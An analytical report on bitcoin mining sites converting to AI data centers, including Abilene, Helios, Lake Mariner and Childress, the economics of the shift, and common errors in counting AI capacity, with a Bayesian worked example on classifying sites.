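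In March 2025 Crusoe agreed to sell its mining business to NYDIG, a bitcoin company. The modules and about 135 employees were to move to NYDIG, which planned to keep mining, so the sale did not turn any of the mines into AI sites. Crusoe kept a major stake in the combined business, according to NBC New York's *Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit*.

None of Crusoe's large AI campuses appears to be a converted mine. Crusoe used the same business method for them as it did at the wells, finding power first and bringing the computers to it.

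### What Lancium first planned for Abilene

Crusoe's largest campus, at Abilene, Texas, was once planned for bitcoin mining but never used for it. The land belongs to Lancium, a Houston energy company that develops sites for large users of electricity. In September 2021, Lancium (2021) announced that the first use of its campus at Fort Stockton, also in Texas, would be a 325 MW bitcoin mine. Lancium planned Abilene as its second campus.

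The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) describes a site of about 800 acres for "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications" that would start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. Lancium again named bitcoin miners among its expected partners when it broke ground, according to EnergyTech's *Lancium Breaks Ground on Company's Abilene Clean Campus*.

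The numbers in the 2021 plan also suggest a mine. The campus would at first have about 100,000 square feet (9,300 m²) of electrical equipment and servers. On the shelf layout assumed earlier for mining machines, 200 MW of them would need about 9,600 m². A single AI building at Abilene has about half that power and covers almost five times the area. The planned investment was $2.4 billion, or at most $2.4 million per megawatt if it covered the full gigawatt. That is close to the cost of a complete mine and about a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for an AI site. (If the money was only for the first 200 MW, it would come to $12 million per megawatt, which is too much for a mine.)

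In July 2024 Lancium and Crusoe announced a 200 MW AI data center at Abilene as the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus. The power figures had hardly changed since 2021, but the type of computer was different. Ali Fenn, Lancium's president, told CNBC that in 2018 bitcoin mining was the only load that suited the company's remote, wind-rich sites, and that AI companies had since begun to look for such sites too.

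A mine probably never ran there. The site history in Baxtel's *Lancium* has no entries between the December 2021 tax agreement and June 2024, when work began on the first AI building. An analyst relying on the site's public documents in 2023 would have labeled it a mine, which matched the plan but not what Crusoe eventually built.

The Development Corporation of Abilene's *New Phase of Development Creates Opportunity for Up to 8 Buildings* (2025) describes the later expansion, with hundreds of jobs promised, compared with 57 in the 2021 plan. Epoch AI now lists the Stargate campus at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, about the total for eight buildings like the first two. Crusoe has announced two more buildings there for Microsoft.

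### Helios, a mine refitted for CoreWeave

Galaxy's Helios site in West Texas is a bitcoin mine converted for AI. Argo Blockchain built it in 2022, with a 125,000-square-foot building and 180 MW of electrical capacity, according to Baxtel. Galaxy, a digital-asset company, bought it late that year for about $65 million. Data Center Map's *Helios Data Center* dates Galaxy's first lease with CoreWeave to November 2024.

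The refit at Helios was visible from above, mostly as changes around the building. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* reports that work had begun by May 2025 and that an image from August showed generator pads and steel frames for chillers. By April 2026, rows of equipment lined both sides of the hall. Epoch AI and Baxtel both say Helios was formerly used for mining, so probably no working mining halls remain there that could be confused with the AI hall.

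It was harder to tell when the AI hall opened. Galaxy began delivering power to CoreWeave in early July 2026, according to SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026). Epoch AI put full operation at August 30, SynMax's satellite-based model gave a date of early October, and the industry database IIR Energy still listed November 30. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site on July 31 and found hot fans on the cooling equipment.

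SynMax has an interest in showing that its drones work better than other organizations' databases, but its explanation for the late estimates is convincing. Its model detects changes in satellite images, and the hall already looked finished in May and June. Epoch AI's date isn't necessarily wrong, since Epoch AI allowed two months for CoreWeave to install its chips. The hot fans show that some computers were running in July, but not how many.

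The first phase uses about 200 MW of gross power to supply 133 MW of IT power, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Digital Completes Phase I of Helios Data Center*. This two-thirds share is similar to that at Core Scientific's sites. Epoch AI expects three more buildings by the start of 2029, for a total of 528 MW. These will be new construction, so the converted part will provide only a quarter of the finished campus's capacity.

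### Lake Mariner, where AI halls stand beside a working mine

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, at a former coal plant in New York State, shows how quickly the balance between mining and AI can change on a mixed campus. TeraWulf (2025) reported 245 MW of mining and 22.5 MW of AI computing there at the end of September 2025. By July 2026, AI capacity had grown to 102 MW, with another 336 MW under construction.

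TeraWulf still mines bitcoin, but TeraWulf (2026) says it is repurposing part of the mining equipment for AI. The company's mining revenue fell from $47.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $12.8 million a year later. At the December 2025 mining income of 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 76 MW of machines running nonstop would earn $12.8 million in a quarter. Most of the 245 MW has therefore probably stopped mining, unless income per kilowatt-hour fell much further in 2026.

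A sharp image can separate the two uses. The mining machines are in long, narrow sheds, while the newer AI halls have rows of coolers on their roofs. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* notes that builders were still installing the generators beside one hall in July. The exception is the WulfDen, a 2 MW building. *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*, by datacenterrichness, describes how it began as a trial for mining and now holds dense servers with cooling units on the backs of the racks. Those units would not be visible from above.

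Images were less reliable for telling which halls were in use. A drone video from May 8, 2026 showed several coolers running at the hall TeraWulf calls CB3, and Epoch AI counted the hall as operational from the end of that month. But the lease didn't start until July 13 (Griffin 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*), so at least some of the May activity was probably testing.

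By contrast, the same drone flight showed the fans stopped at another hall, which is leased to the Emirati company Core42. Yet Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* counts this hall as operational from the end of March, based on TeraWulf's statements. Core42 may have been paying for a hall it wasn't using yet, or the day may have been cool enough that the fans didn't need to run.

Several companies can separate a former miner from the AI work done in its building. TeraWulf owns the three largest AI halls and leases them to Fluidstack, which rents out AI computing. Epoch AI thinks the chips are Google's TPUs, lists AI XPV Platform as their owner, and names Anthropic as the likely user. Google backs part of Fluidstack's rent.

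### Childress, Ellendale and Rockdale

IREN is building a series of liquid-cooled data centers called Horizon beside the original mining halls at its 750 MW site in Childress, Texas. Baxtel's *IREN* describes each one as having three data halls, a cooling plant and a block of fans. Construction of the first began in June 2025, and Microsoft accepted it in August 2026. Data Center Map's *IREN Horizon 1* lists it with 50 MW of IT power, batteries, diesel generators and racks of up to 200 kW. IREN aims to deliver the next three in early 2027.

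Baxtel reports that IREN is also converting the old mining halls into 15 halls for air-cooled AI servers. These may be the hardest AI halls to recognize at any site in this comparison. Helios gained long rows of outdoor equipment, but these halls could keep their fans and wall openings because they will still be air-cooled. New generators might reveal the conversion if the customers want backup power. Some of the old halls may still be used for mining during the conversion, and the Horizon buildings are only a few hundred meters away.

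Applied Digital, called Applied Blockchain until April 2022, started by hosting other companies' mining machines, including at Ellendale, North Dakota. It began building its first AI hall there in October 2023, more than a year and a half before CoreWeave signed a lease. CoreWeave's leases now cover 400 MW in three new buildings. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Ellendale ND*, the first building has been in service since late 2025, and the second was nearly finished in June 2026, with chillers on its roof. Baxtel's *Applied Digital* now lists the second as fully delivered. Epoch AI's record covers only the AI halls, so it doesn't show whether mining continues nearby.

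Riot Platforms has moved more slowly. S&P Global (2022) reported that Riot's mine at Rockdale, Texas, would use 570 MW by the end of that year, and it now uses 700 MW. Riot says the site also supports data center operations, but it is unclear from that description how much of the power serves AI.

| Site | How AI arrived | AI tenant | Mining in late 2026 | Can images separate AI halls from mining halls? |
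|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | New campus on land once planned for mining | Oracle, for OpenAI | Probably never took place | No mining halls to confuse with them |
| Helios | Refitted mining building, with new halls to follow | CoreWeave | Ended | Yes, by the chillers and generators added outside |
| Lake Mariner | New halls beside a mine | Core42 and Fluidstack | Continues, much reduced | Yes, except for one 2 MW building |
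| Childress | New halls and refitted mining halls | Microsoft in the new halls | Possible in halls not yet refitted | New halls yes, refitted halls probably not |
| Ellendale | New halls | CoreWeave | Unclear | The AI halls have rooftop chillers |
| Rockdale | Unclear | Unclear | Continues | Unclear |

### Why miners are leaving

About every four years, bitcoin's software halves the number of new coins miners earn for each solved puzzle. It last did so in April 2024. JPMorgan Chase analysts quoted by CNBC said this cut the industry's revenues in half and led some operators to look for ways to leave the business.

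A miner's profit falls faster than its revenue because the electricity bill stays the same. During 2025, revenue from a 2022-era machine fell by about a third, to 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A miner paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power would have seen its margin fall from 7 cents to 2.7, a drop of more than 60%. Bitcoin's block reward is due to halve again in 2028.

AI leases offer steadier income than mining, and for much longer. In mid-2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 401 MW from TeraWulf at a new campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years. The lease is worth about $19 billion, or $2.4 million a year per megawatt. Building the campus should cost $10–12 million per megawatt, so four or five years of rent would cover construction, before interest and running costs.

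A lease gives a bank a more predictable basis for a loan than the price of bitcoin in ten years, so the tenant's credit matters almost as much as the rent. At Hawesville, Google will either take over the lease or make a payment to reduce the debt if Anthropic defaults after the lease starts. Galaxy borrowed $1.4 billion for Helios, more than 20 times what it had paid for the mine.

Some of these projects may not pay off. In the second quarter of 2026, TeraWulf paid $56.4 million in interest and earned only $31.9 million from its AI leases, because it had borrowed for halls that weren't finished. It expects about $700 million a year in rent once all 438 MW at Lake Mariner are in use, so a long delay would be expensive.

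IREN has taken on a different kind of risk because it sells computing rather than space. Its five-year contract with Microsoft is worth $9.7 billion, or $9.7 million a year per megawatt if all four Horizon buildings have 50 MW each. That is several times what TeraWulf charges, but IREN's price also has to cover the chips, which would cost about $26 million per megawatt with their network, based on Epoch AI's estimate. After the contract ends, IREN will need customers for those chips, which will be competing with newer ones.

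Miners also already have grid connections, which are scarce. Galaxy's *Surging Demand for Compute and Power* cites an estimate by the real estate firm JLL that a new connection takes four years in most markets. Galaxy benefits from that scarcity, but other companies describe the same problem. A consultant quoted in Latitude Media's *How AI neoclouds are reshaping the grid* says many investors want to see a power contract before they will fund a new AI cloud company. Galaxy paid roughly $360,000 per megawatt for Helios, including the building, which was a good price if it saved years of waiting.

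### Why some mines make poor AI sites

A grid connection is less useful for AI if the grid operator can interrupt it. Lancium designed its first campuses as "controllable loads," which turn their power use up or down to help balance wind and solar power, and its technology can respond in as little as five seconds. This suits miners, who lose less money when they switch off. If a 100 MW site had to switch off for 200 hours a year, the earlier estimates imply that a mine would lose about $1.5 million in income, while an AI cluster would waste about $17 million of hardware time. On-site generation, such as Abilene's gas plant, can keep the chips running when the grid can't supply them.

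Other mines are too small or too temporary to become AI training sites. Crusoe's modules at oil wells averaged 0.6 MW each, and the supply of gas falls as a well ages. An operator could fill one module with GPUs, but couldn't combine hundreds of modules scattered over seven states into a training cluster. It made more sense for Crusoe to sell them as mines and start again on a large site.

Distance from a city is less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Ellendale, Childress and Helios are all remote, and all have large AI tenants. AI sites do need good fiber, though, which a mine can do without. IREN's *Childress* advertises two physically separate fiber routes, so that one cut cable wouldn't take the site offline. A miner with a single slow connection would have to pay for new cable, which is a minor cost for a 500 MW campus but could be too much for a 10 MW one.

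The best candidates for conversion to AI are therefore large mines with firm power and room to build. Smaller mines and those with interruptible power are more likely to keep mining, so the remaining mines may become harder to find in overhead imagery as the largest ones convert.

### How much of the announced capacity is running

Former miners have signed contracts for much more AI capacity than they have delivered. The table gives IT power, or the nearest figure the companies report.

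| Company or site | Under contract or planned for a named tenant | Running or earning rent | Date of the running figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, all sites | About 1,100 MW | 485 MW | Third quarter of 2026 |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner and Hawesville | 839 MW | 102 MW | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Galaxy, Helios | 528 MW | 133 MW | July 2026 |
| Applied Digital, Ellendale | 400 MW | 100 MW, or 250 MW with the second building | Late 2026 |
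| IREN, Horizon 1 to 4 at Childress | About 200 MW, if all four are the same size | 50 MW | August 2026 |
| Total | About 3,070 MW | 870–1,020 MW | |

About 30% of the capacity in the table was therefore in use. The share was probably a little higher by December, because two of the four data halls in TeraWulf's CB4 building had their tenant's equipment switched on by early November, though they weren't earning rent yet. Epoch AI had projected that the whole building would be running by the end of October.

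Crusoe's figures are harder to add because they may include cooling. In June 2026 Crusoe put its contracted capacity at nearly 5 GW across its data centers and cloud business. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, the 824 MW of IT power at Abilene would be about 1.15 GW of facility power, a little under a quarter of Crusoe's contracted capacity.

Other miners are only starting to move into AI. Cipher Digital recorded its first AI lease revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Amir's *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (2026) reports that the developer AiOnX paid $500 million in June for a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to convert its sites.

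Companies also announce power that no tenant has rented and that the grid may not be able to supply for years. Galaxy has approval for 1.63 GW at Helios but talks of 3.6 GW. TeraWulf says it has contracted for up to 1 GW of electric service at another Kentucky site, Muskie. Deliveries of the first 500 MW should begin in 2028, but the rest needs new generation. The local utility has proposed a gas plant to supply it, but regulators haven't approved the plant, and it isn't due until 2031.

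## Misclassifications and what they do to counts

Most errors in counts of AI sites have a few common causes, and each usually makes the total either too high or too low. Analysts overestimate the total when they count announced capacity as running, list a site twice or mistake gross power for IT power. They underestimate it when they overlook AI chips in ordinary cloud buildings.

Several errors at one site can multiply. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific's campus at Denton, Texas, had 67 MW of IT power in use for AI. An analyst who assumed that all of the site's 394 MW of gross power was running AI chips, and counted it under both the landlord and the tenant, would get 788 MW, almost 12 times the actual figure.

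### Announced capacity counted as running

According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave has 260 MW of power under contract at Denton. An analyst who counted the whole contract as installed at the end of 2025 would have reached a total almost four times too high, including about 188,000 H100-equivalents that weren't there yet.

The gap between reported and leased AI capacity was wider at Lake Mariner in New York State. When TeraWulf reported 22.5 MW of AI capacity there in 2025, it had already signed AI leases for more than 520 MW. Counting the site's 245 MW of mining capacity as converted to AI would also have overstated its AI capacity about 12-fold.

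Careful trackers make this kind of mistake too. Epoch AI had counted 600 MW as running at Abilene from April 1, 2026. An Oracle post then implied that only 200 MW was in operation, or about 300 MW of facility power by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI moved the 600 MW to late May, according to its *Changelog*. If the 600 MW was also facility power, the listing had been about double the operating capacity for three weeks. By autumn Epoch AI was probably undercounting, because in late October it raised its figure for Abilene's IT power from 421 to 618 MW.

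Projected capacity can also be counted as running when the projected date passes. Epoch AI had projected that TeraWulf's half-finished CB4 building would be fully running by October 31, 2026. On that date, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log generated automatically from the database, showed one Lake Mariner listing rising from 42 to 210 MW under "buildout progress." Only two of CB4's four halls were switched on. If the halls are the same size, about 126 MW was running, so the listing was two-thirds too high.

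### Old labels and double listings

A converted site can keep its old label for years. Slater's *America 500*, a private list of American data centers, describes Denton as "Bitcoin/AI infrastructure". It estimates the site's cost at $1.6 billion, using a model for mines and basic buildings that assumes $4 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's cost model gives about twice that total for construction alone.

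Old labels distort counts most when an analyst combines sources. The federal list of bitcoin mines dates from early 2024, so anyone who added it to a current AI database could count a site twice if it has since converted from mining to AI.

Baxtel's *Core Scientific* lists the Denton campus under its landlord, with a separate entry for CoreWeave 0.02 miles (about 32 meters) away. Baxtel describes CoreWeave as the tenant of the same campus, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled. But a program that added up the entries could count 262 MW twice, and a check for identical names or coordinates wouldn't catch the duplicate.

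The Lake Mariner campus appears under separate names based on its landlord, tenant and location. D-C Radar's *Every data center we're tracking* has a 68 MW entry in Barker and a 360 MW entry in Somerset. These are one campus, since TeraWulf's *Our Sites* places Lake Mariner on the site of the former Somerset coal plant. The two entries add up to 428 MW, close to the 438 MW planned there, so they may cover different buildings. If so, the site count is one too high, but the planned power is about right.

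Epoch AI has changed which buildings its Lake Mariner entry covers. In July 2026, *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* listed 100 MW for all the AI buildings together. By late August, Epoch AI had moved the Core42 buildings to a separate entry and renamed the original "Anthropic Lake Mariner," now listed at 42 MW. Someone comparing the two versions might think that 58 MW had shut down, and someone who included both in a total would count 42 MW twice.

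Data Center Map's *Lake Mariner Data* avoids some of this confusion by grouping TeraWulf's buildings and the Core42 site under one campus listing. An analyst can then count either campuses or buildings, as long as the total doesn't include both.

### Power and chips in the wrong unit

Gross power is about 1.5 times IT power at many converted sites, so counting gross power as IT power overstates their computing capacity by about half. For a campus with 1.5 GW of gross power and 1 GW of IT power, the error is 500 MW, more than the entire Denton campus.

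An analyst can find several plausible figures for a single site, such as Denton. Within a few lines, Lockwood's *AI datacenters* gives Denton's total power, the capacity of the neighboring gas plant and an early minimum for CoreWeave's lease.

| Figure for Denton | What it measures | Error if read as IT power in use in July 2026 (262 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 394 MW | Gross power of the site | 50% too high |
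| 391 MW | "Operating" power in Slater's list, probably gross | 49% too high |
| 260 MW | Power under contract to CoreWeave | 1% too low |
| 225 MW | Capacity of the gas plant nearby | 14% too low |
| 70 MW | Minimum leased to CoreWeave in Lockwood's notes | 73% too low |

The opposite mistake is to correct a figure that doesn't need correcting. An analyst who assumed that 262 MW was gross power and divided it by 1.4 would get 187 MW, almost 30% too low. Companies often describe their capacity ambiguously enough to allow either mistake. TeraWulf called its 22.5 MW at Lake Mariner "HPC capacity" (high-performance computing), but Epoch AI treats it as facility power because the two AI buildings then in use had about 18 MW of IT power.

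Chip counts can be misread in similar ways. An Nvidia GB200 superchip contains two B200 GPUs, and an NVL72 rack contains 72. When companies announce "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips," they usually mean 50,000 B200 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. Reading the figure as superchips would double the count, and reading it as racks would multiply the count by 72.

Nvidia also tends to advertise a chip's speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros in a model and double the advertised speed. Comparing a new chip's sparse speed with the H100's ordinary speed therefore doubles the estimated number of H100-equivalents, even if the analyst has identified the chip and counted the units correctly.

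Mistakes about equipment can be larger still, as with Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater in Wisconsin.

### AI in ordinary buildings, and ordinary buildings counted as AI

A count of AI chips will be too low if it relies on visible cooling, which misses the chips in Amazon's standard buildings, or on new construction, which misses the 129,000 H100s that Meta installed in five older data centers.

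Trying to correct an undercount can produce an overcount. Epoch AI's listing for Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio included five existing data centers that it thought Meta had filled with H100s, as well as a tent. An industry expert familiar with the project told the researchers that Meta had put the H100s in other buildings and that the tent wasn't for AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed all six structures and lowered its estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which was about 20% too high, to 1.0 million.

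The correction fixed the figure for Prometheus but didn't show where the 129,000 chips were. Unless Epoch AI lists them at another site, its overall total is now 129,000 too low.

Old campuses with new buildings are especially easy to misclassify. Google's site at Council Bluffs, Iowa, dates to 2014, but its D-C Radar entry covers only the buildings added to the east since 2024, which probably have most of the AI computing. Labeling the whole campus as AI would add a decade of conventional servers to the AI count. Separating buildings by age is a sensible compromise, though it will miss any AI chips that Google has put in the older ones.

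### Mines described as AI

Sweden has the clearest cases of owners accused of deliberately mislabeling their sites. TheEnergyMag's *Sweden Demands $90M from Crypto Miners in Allegedly Evaded Tax* (2024) reports that the Swedish Tax Agency investigated 21 data centers between 2020 and 2023 and concluded that 18 had concealed cryptocurrency mining. Those companies had claimed to sell computing for AI, computer graphics and research. Such sales can qualify a business to recover value-added tax (VAT) on its equipment, but mining doesn't. The agency demanded 990 million kronor, or about $91 million.

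The 18 out of 21 figure shows that an owner's description is weak evidence when a tax refund depends on it. It isn't an error rate for Swedish data centers in general, since tax inspectors presumably chose sites they already suspected. Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills* reports later tax demands for nearly 540 million kronor from six companies.

Some owners reject the agency's view. According to TheEnergyMag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI*, the mining company HIVE argues that it sold computing capacity to identifiable customers, such as a mining pool, where miners combine their machines and share the income. Two Swedish courts have ruled against HIVE, which has asked Sweden's highest administrative court for permission to appeal. The argument is partly about who bought the hashing, so both sides could agree on what the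 machines did and still disagree about the label.

The definition also depended on the tax. To qualify for a lower electricity tax, a data center needed at least 0.1 MW of installed power and had to belong to a business that mainly did information processing or similar work (*HFD 2022 ref. 5*, a ruling by Sweden's highest administrative court). The judges consulted an encyclopedia and a dictionary and decided that a cryptocurrency mine met the definition (Norstedts Juridik, *Ordbok gav lägre el skatt för kryptovaluta*). A mine could therefore be a data center for electricity tax but not a seller of computing services for VAT. Sweden abolished the lower rate in July 2023.

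The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022) found that even tax investigators, with their legal powers, had difficulty working out who had access to the equipment and what business a site conducted. An outside analyst working from a company website and a satellite image has much less information.

A mine mislabeled as an AI site may also become one later. HIVE is converting a 7 MW Swedish site for AI and plans to convert a 32 MW one. If a database had listed the larger site as AI while it was still mining, the count would have included about 28,000 H100-equivalents that did not exist, assuming Abilene's ratio of computing to facility power.

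### A worked example with two signs

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an analyst's estimate of what a site is. In an invented example, 100 candidate sites consist of 30 AI sites, 50 cloud sites and 20 mines. Outdoor chillers and generators appear together at 90% of the AI sites, 60% of the cloud sites and 5% of the mines.

The analyst then finds a local document that mentions GPUs. Suppose such documents exist for 40% of AI sites and 4% of other sites, where the mentions come from mistakes or abandoned plans.

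| Type of site | All candidates | With chillers and generators | With the GPU document too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 27 | 10.8 |
| Cloud | 50 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Mine | 20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 12.04 |
| Chance that a site is AI | 30% | 47% | 90% |

The chillers and generators reduce the chance that the site is a mine from 20% to less than 2%. They raise the chance of AI only to 47%, and cloud remains slightly more likely at 52%. The document is far stronger evidence for AI over cloud because it is ten times as common at AI sites as at cloud sites. Not finding one is weaker evidence and would lower the chance of AI from 47% to about 35%.

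The second calculation assumes that, among sites of the same type, having chillers and generators makes the document neither more nor less likely. In general, the rule is

chance of AI = AI sites with both signs ÷ all sites with both signs

To find how many sites have both signs, the analyst needs to know how common the second is among sites with the first, which can be very different from how common it is among all sites.

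Suppose the second sign were an air permit for the same generators, also found at 90%, 60% and 5% of sites. Multiplying again would raise the chance of AI to 57%. But the analyst has already seen the generators, so the permit adds almost no information, and the chance should stay close to 47%.

Other signs share a cause less obviously. A large substation, a water permit, rows of chillers and a hot thermal image can all result from high power use. An analyst who multiplied in these four signs, using the same invented frequencies, would reach 82% without learning anything that distinguishes an AI site from an equally large cloud site.

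Several sources can share one origin, as when ten news stories repeat the same press release. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes a public tracker that uses Epoch AI's data as its baseline, so agreement between the tracker and Epoch AI isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI in turn learned of Crusoe's Goodnight site from Aterio, a company that sells data on data centers.

A count shouldn't force every site into one category. With the same numbers, labeling all 58 sites with chillers and generators as AI would give a count more than twice the true 27. Giving each site its most likely label would classify all 58 as cloud and count no AI sites. Adding up each site's probability of being AI gives 27, which is correct for the group even though no single site has a reliable label.

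### How a label gets into research

*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026), a study of AI and the power grid, depends heavily on a commercial label. It compares areas near AI data centers with other areas before and after companies release large language models. It estimates that AI raised wholesale electricity prices by up to 25% in the worst-affected zone of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the eastern half of the country, and finds the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 extra power outages a year near AI sites.

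To decide which areas had AI, the study linked each model to the company that released it, and then to all the data centers run by or for that company that Aterio classifies as AI. A utility's whole territory counted as exposed if it had at least one such site, so a single wrong label could put the territory in the wrong group.

Aterio's *About our Data Centers Dataset* explains how the company estimates a site's power, but not how it decides that a site is for AI. Golden and colleagues describe the label as a site's primary use, so it is unclear how a campus that is half AI and half cloud would be labeled. The label is also new, while their data on power plants cover 2021 to 2023. If the label reflects current use, a building that switched to AI in 2024 would count as an AI site throughout those years.

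Random mistakes in the label would usually make the measured effect too small:

measured effect = true effect × (share of labeled areas with AI − share of unlabeled areas with AI)

If the shares were 80% and 10%, for example, the study would find only 70% of the true effect. Nonrandom mistakes can make the estimated effect too large. If Aterio tended to label the newest and fastest-growing sites as AI, the study could attribute the effects of ordinary growth to AI.

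Golden and colleagues acknowledge that training may happen at other companies' sites and that they may have linked some activity to the wrong place. They matched areas with similar weather, fuel prices and earlier load growth, then reran the analysis with random locations and dates and found no effect. These checks make a chance result less likely, but they can't show whether the labeled sites were running AI or were just large data centers.

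The researchers also repeated the power plant analysis using only confirmed training locations. They report a mean effect of 74 megawatt-hours (MWh), compared with 5 to 6 MWh in their main results. Puzzlingly, they describe the stricter results as weaker. If the figures measure the same thing, the effect was over ten times larger at confirmed sites. That would make sense if the broader label included many sites with no training.

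The 25% price increase could not be checked this way because the known training locations are outside PJM. That estimate relies only on the broader label, so it is the most exposed to errors in that label.

Treating all data centers as "AI" is a subtler error. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) opens with the growth of data centers "powering artificial intelligence," although its title covers data centers in general. A reader who attributed such a study's totals to AI would be including the environmental impact of ordinary cloud computing.

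### Whether energy estimates include mining

Most estimates of data center electricity use leave out bitcoin mines, but many grid statistics include them. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covers 2,132 sites, or 78% of American data centers, and excludes mining because other researchers had already studied it extensively. Despite the paper's title, its total includes non-AI computing.

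| Estimate or category | How it treats mining |
|---|---|
| Federal estimate for US data centers in 2023: 176 TWh | Excludes it |
| A common worldwide estimate for 2022: 240–340 TWh | Excludes it; mining used about another 110 TWh |
| *Environmental Burden*: 2,132 US sites, 2023–24 | Excludes it |
| ERCOT's list of requests from large loads, December 2025: 226,000 MW | Includes it as a separate 9% |
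| ERCOT's draft definition of a "computational load" | Includes it with AI and cloud |

Adding mining would raise the worldwide estimate by 32% to 46%. The difference between a total that includes mining and one that doesn't could therefore look like several years of growth.

Converting bitcoin mines to AI sites also creates a false impression of growth. Suppose a converted mine has a 100 MW grid connection and uses 70% of that power on average. Data center statistics that exclude mining would rise by about 0.6 TWh a year, even if the site used no more electricity than before. Someone who treated the increase as new demand on the grid would overstate the need for power plants.

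Forecasts can also differ in what they measure. The Federation of American Scientists cites a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that data centers will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030. Golden and colleagues cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast of 6.7–12% by 2028. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that EPRI's estimate is closer to a map of where developers want the grid to expand, and that an announced project is only a claim on power. The gap between the two forecasts may therefore partly reflect projects that developers will never build.

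### How trackers correct errors and record doubt

Epoch AI's automatic log separates "revisions" from "buildout progress," because a number can rise when a site grows or when an earlier estimate was wrong. On November 6, 2026, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after its researchers changed their view of which chips were inside. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW, so the error that nearly doubled the estimate of computing capacity would have had almost no effect on a count in megawatts.

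Some revisions change the listed chip owner from a site's landlord to its likely tenant. In October, Epoch AI replaced VNET, a data center operator, with ByteDance at a site in China, but marked the new name "speculative." This is more useful than keeping the old name, provided that people who copy the data also copy the warning.

Corrections don't automatically reach copies or older versions. Baxtel's page for Denton still includes a note that CoreWeave is buying Core Scientific, although the site history on the same page records that shareholders rejected the deal in October 2025. Volunteer data can have similar problems. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas* takes its locations from OpenStreetMap, and the laboratory is still checking them.

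Aterio fills gaps in its power data with a statistical model based on building size and other features, and gives an 80% range for each estimate. The ranges are helpful but may be too narrow for unusual buildings. Denton has about three times as much IT power per square meter as an Abilene building, so a model that relied mainly on floor area could be badly wrong about one of them. Aterio found that new and planned sites often depart from the usual relationship between size and power.

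Epoch AI keeps IT power and facility power in separate columns and records the evidence behind each date. In March 2026, its researchers noted that fewer cars were parked beside Abilene's third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, which suggested that the newer two weren't fully running. Epoch AI also labels chip type and chip quantity separately, each as an "estimate" or a "company disclosure." The type and quantity of the 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips listed at Abilene in May 2026 are both estimates, though Epoch AI is confident about who owns and uses them.
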